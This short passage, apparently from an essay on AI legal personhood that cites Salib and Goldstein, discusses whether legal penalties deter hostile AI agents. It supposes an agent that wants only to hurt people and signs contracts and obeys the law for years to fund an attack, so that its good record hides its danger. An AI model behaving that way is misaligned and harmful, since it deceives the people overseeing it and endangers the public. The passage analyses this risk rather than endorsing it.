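Penalties may still deter a hostile agent that wants something besides hurting people. If it also wants to make paperclips, for example, a court can threaten to take its metal. An agent that wants only to hurt people might sign contracts and obey the law for years to pay for an attack. Salib and Goldstein's proposed ban on buying weapons would make this harder for as long as people could enforce it, but the agent's good record in business would be no evidence that it was safe.
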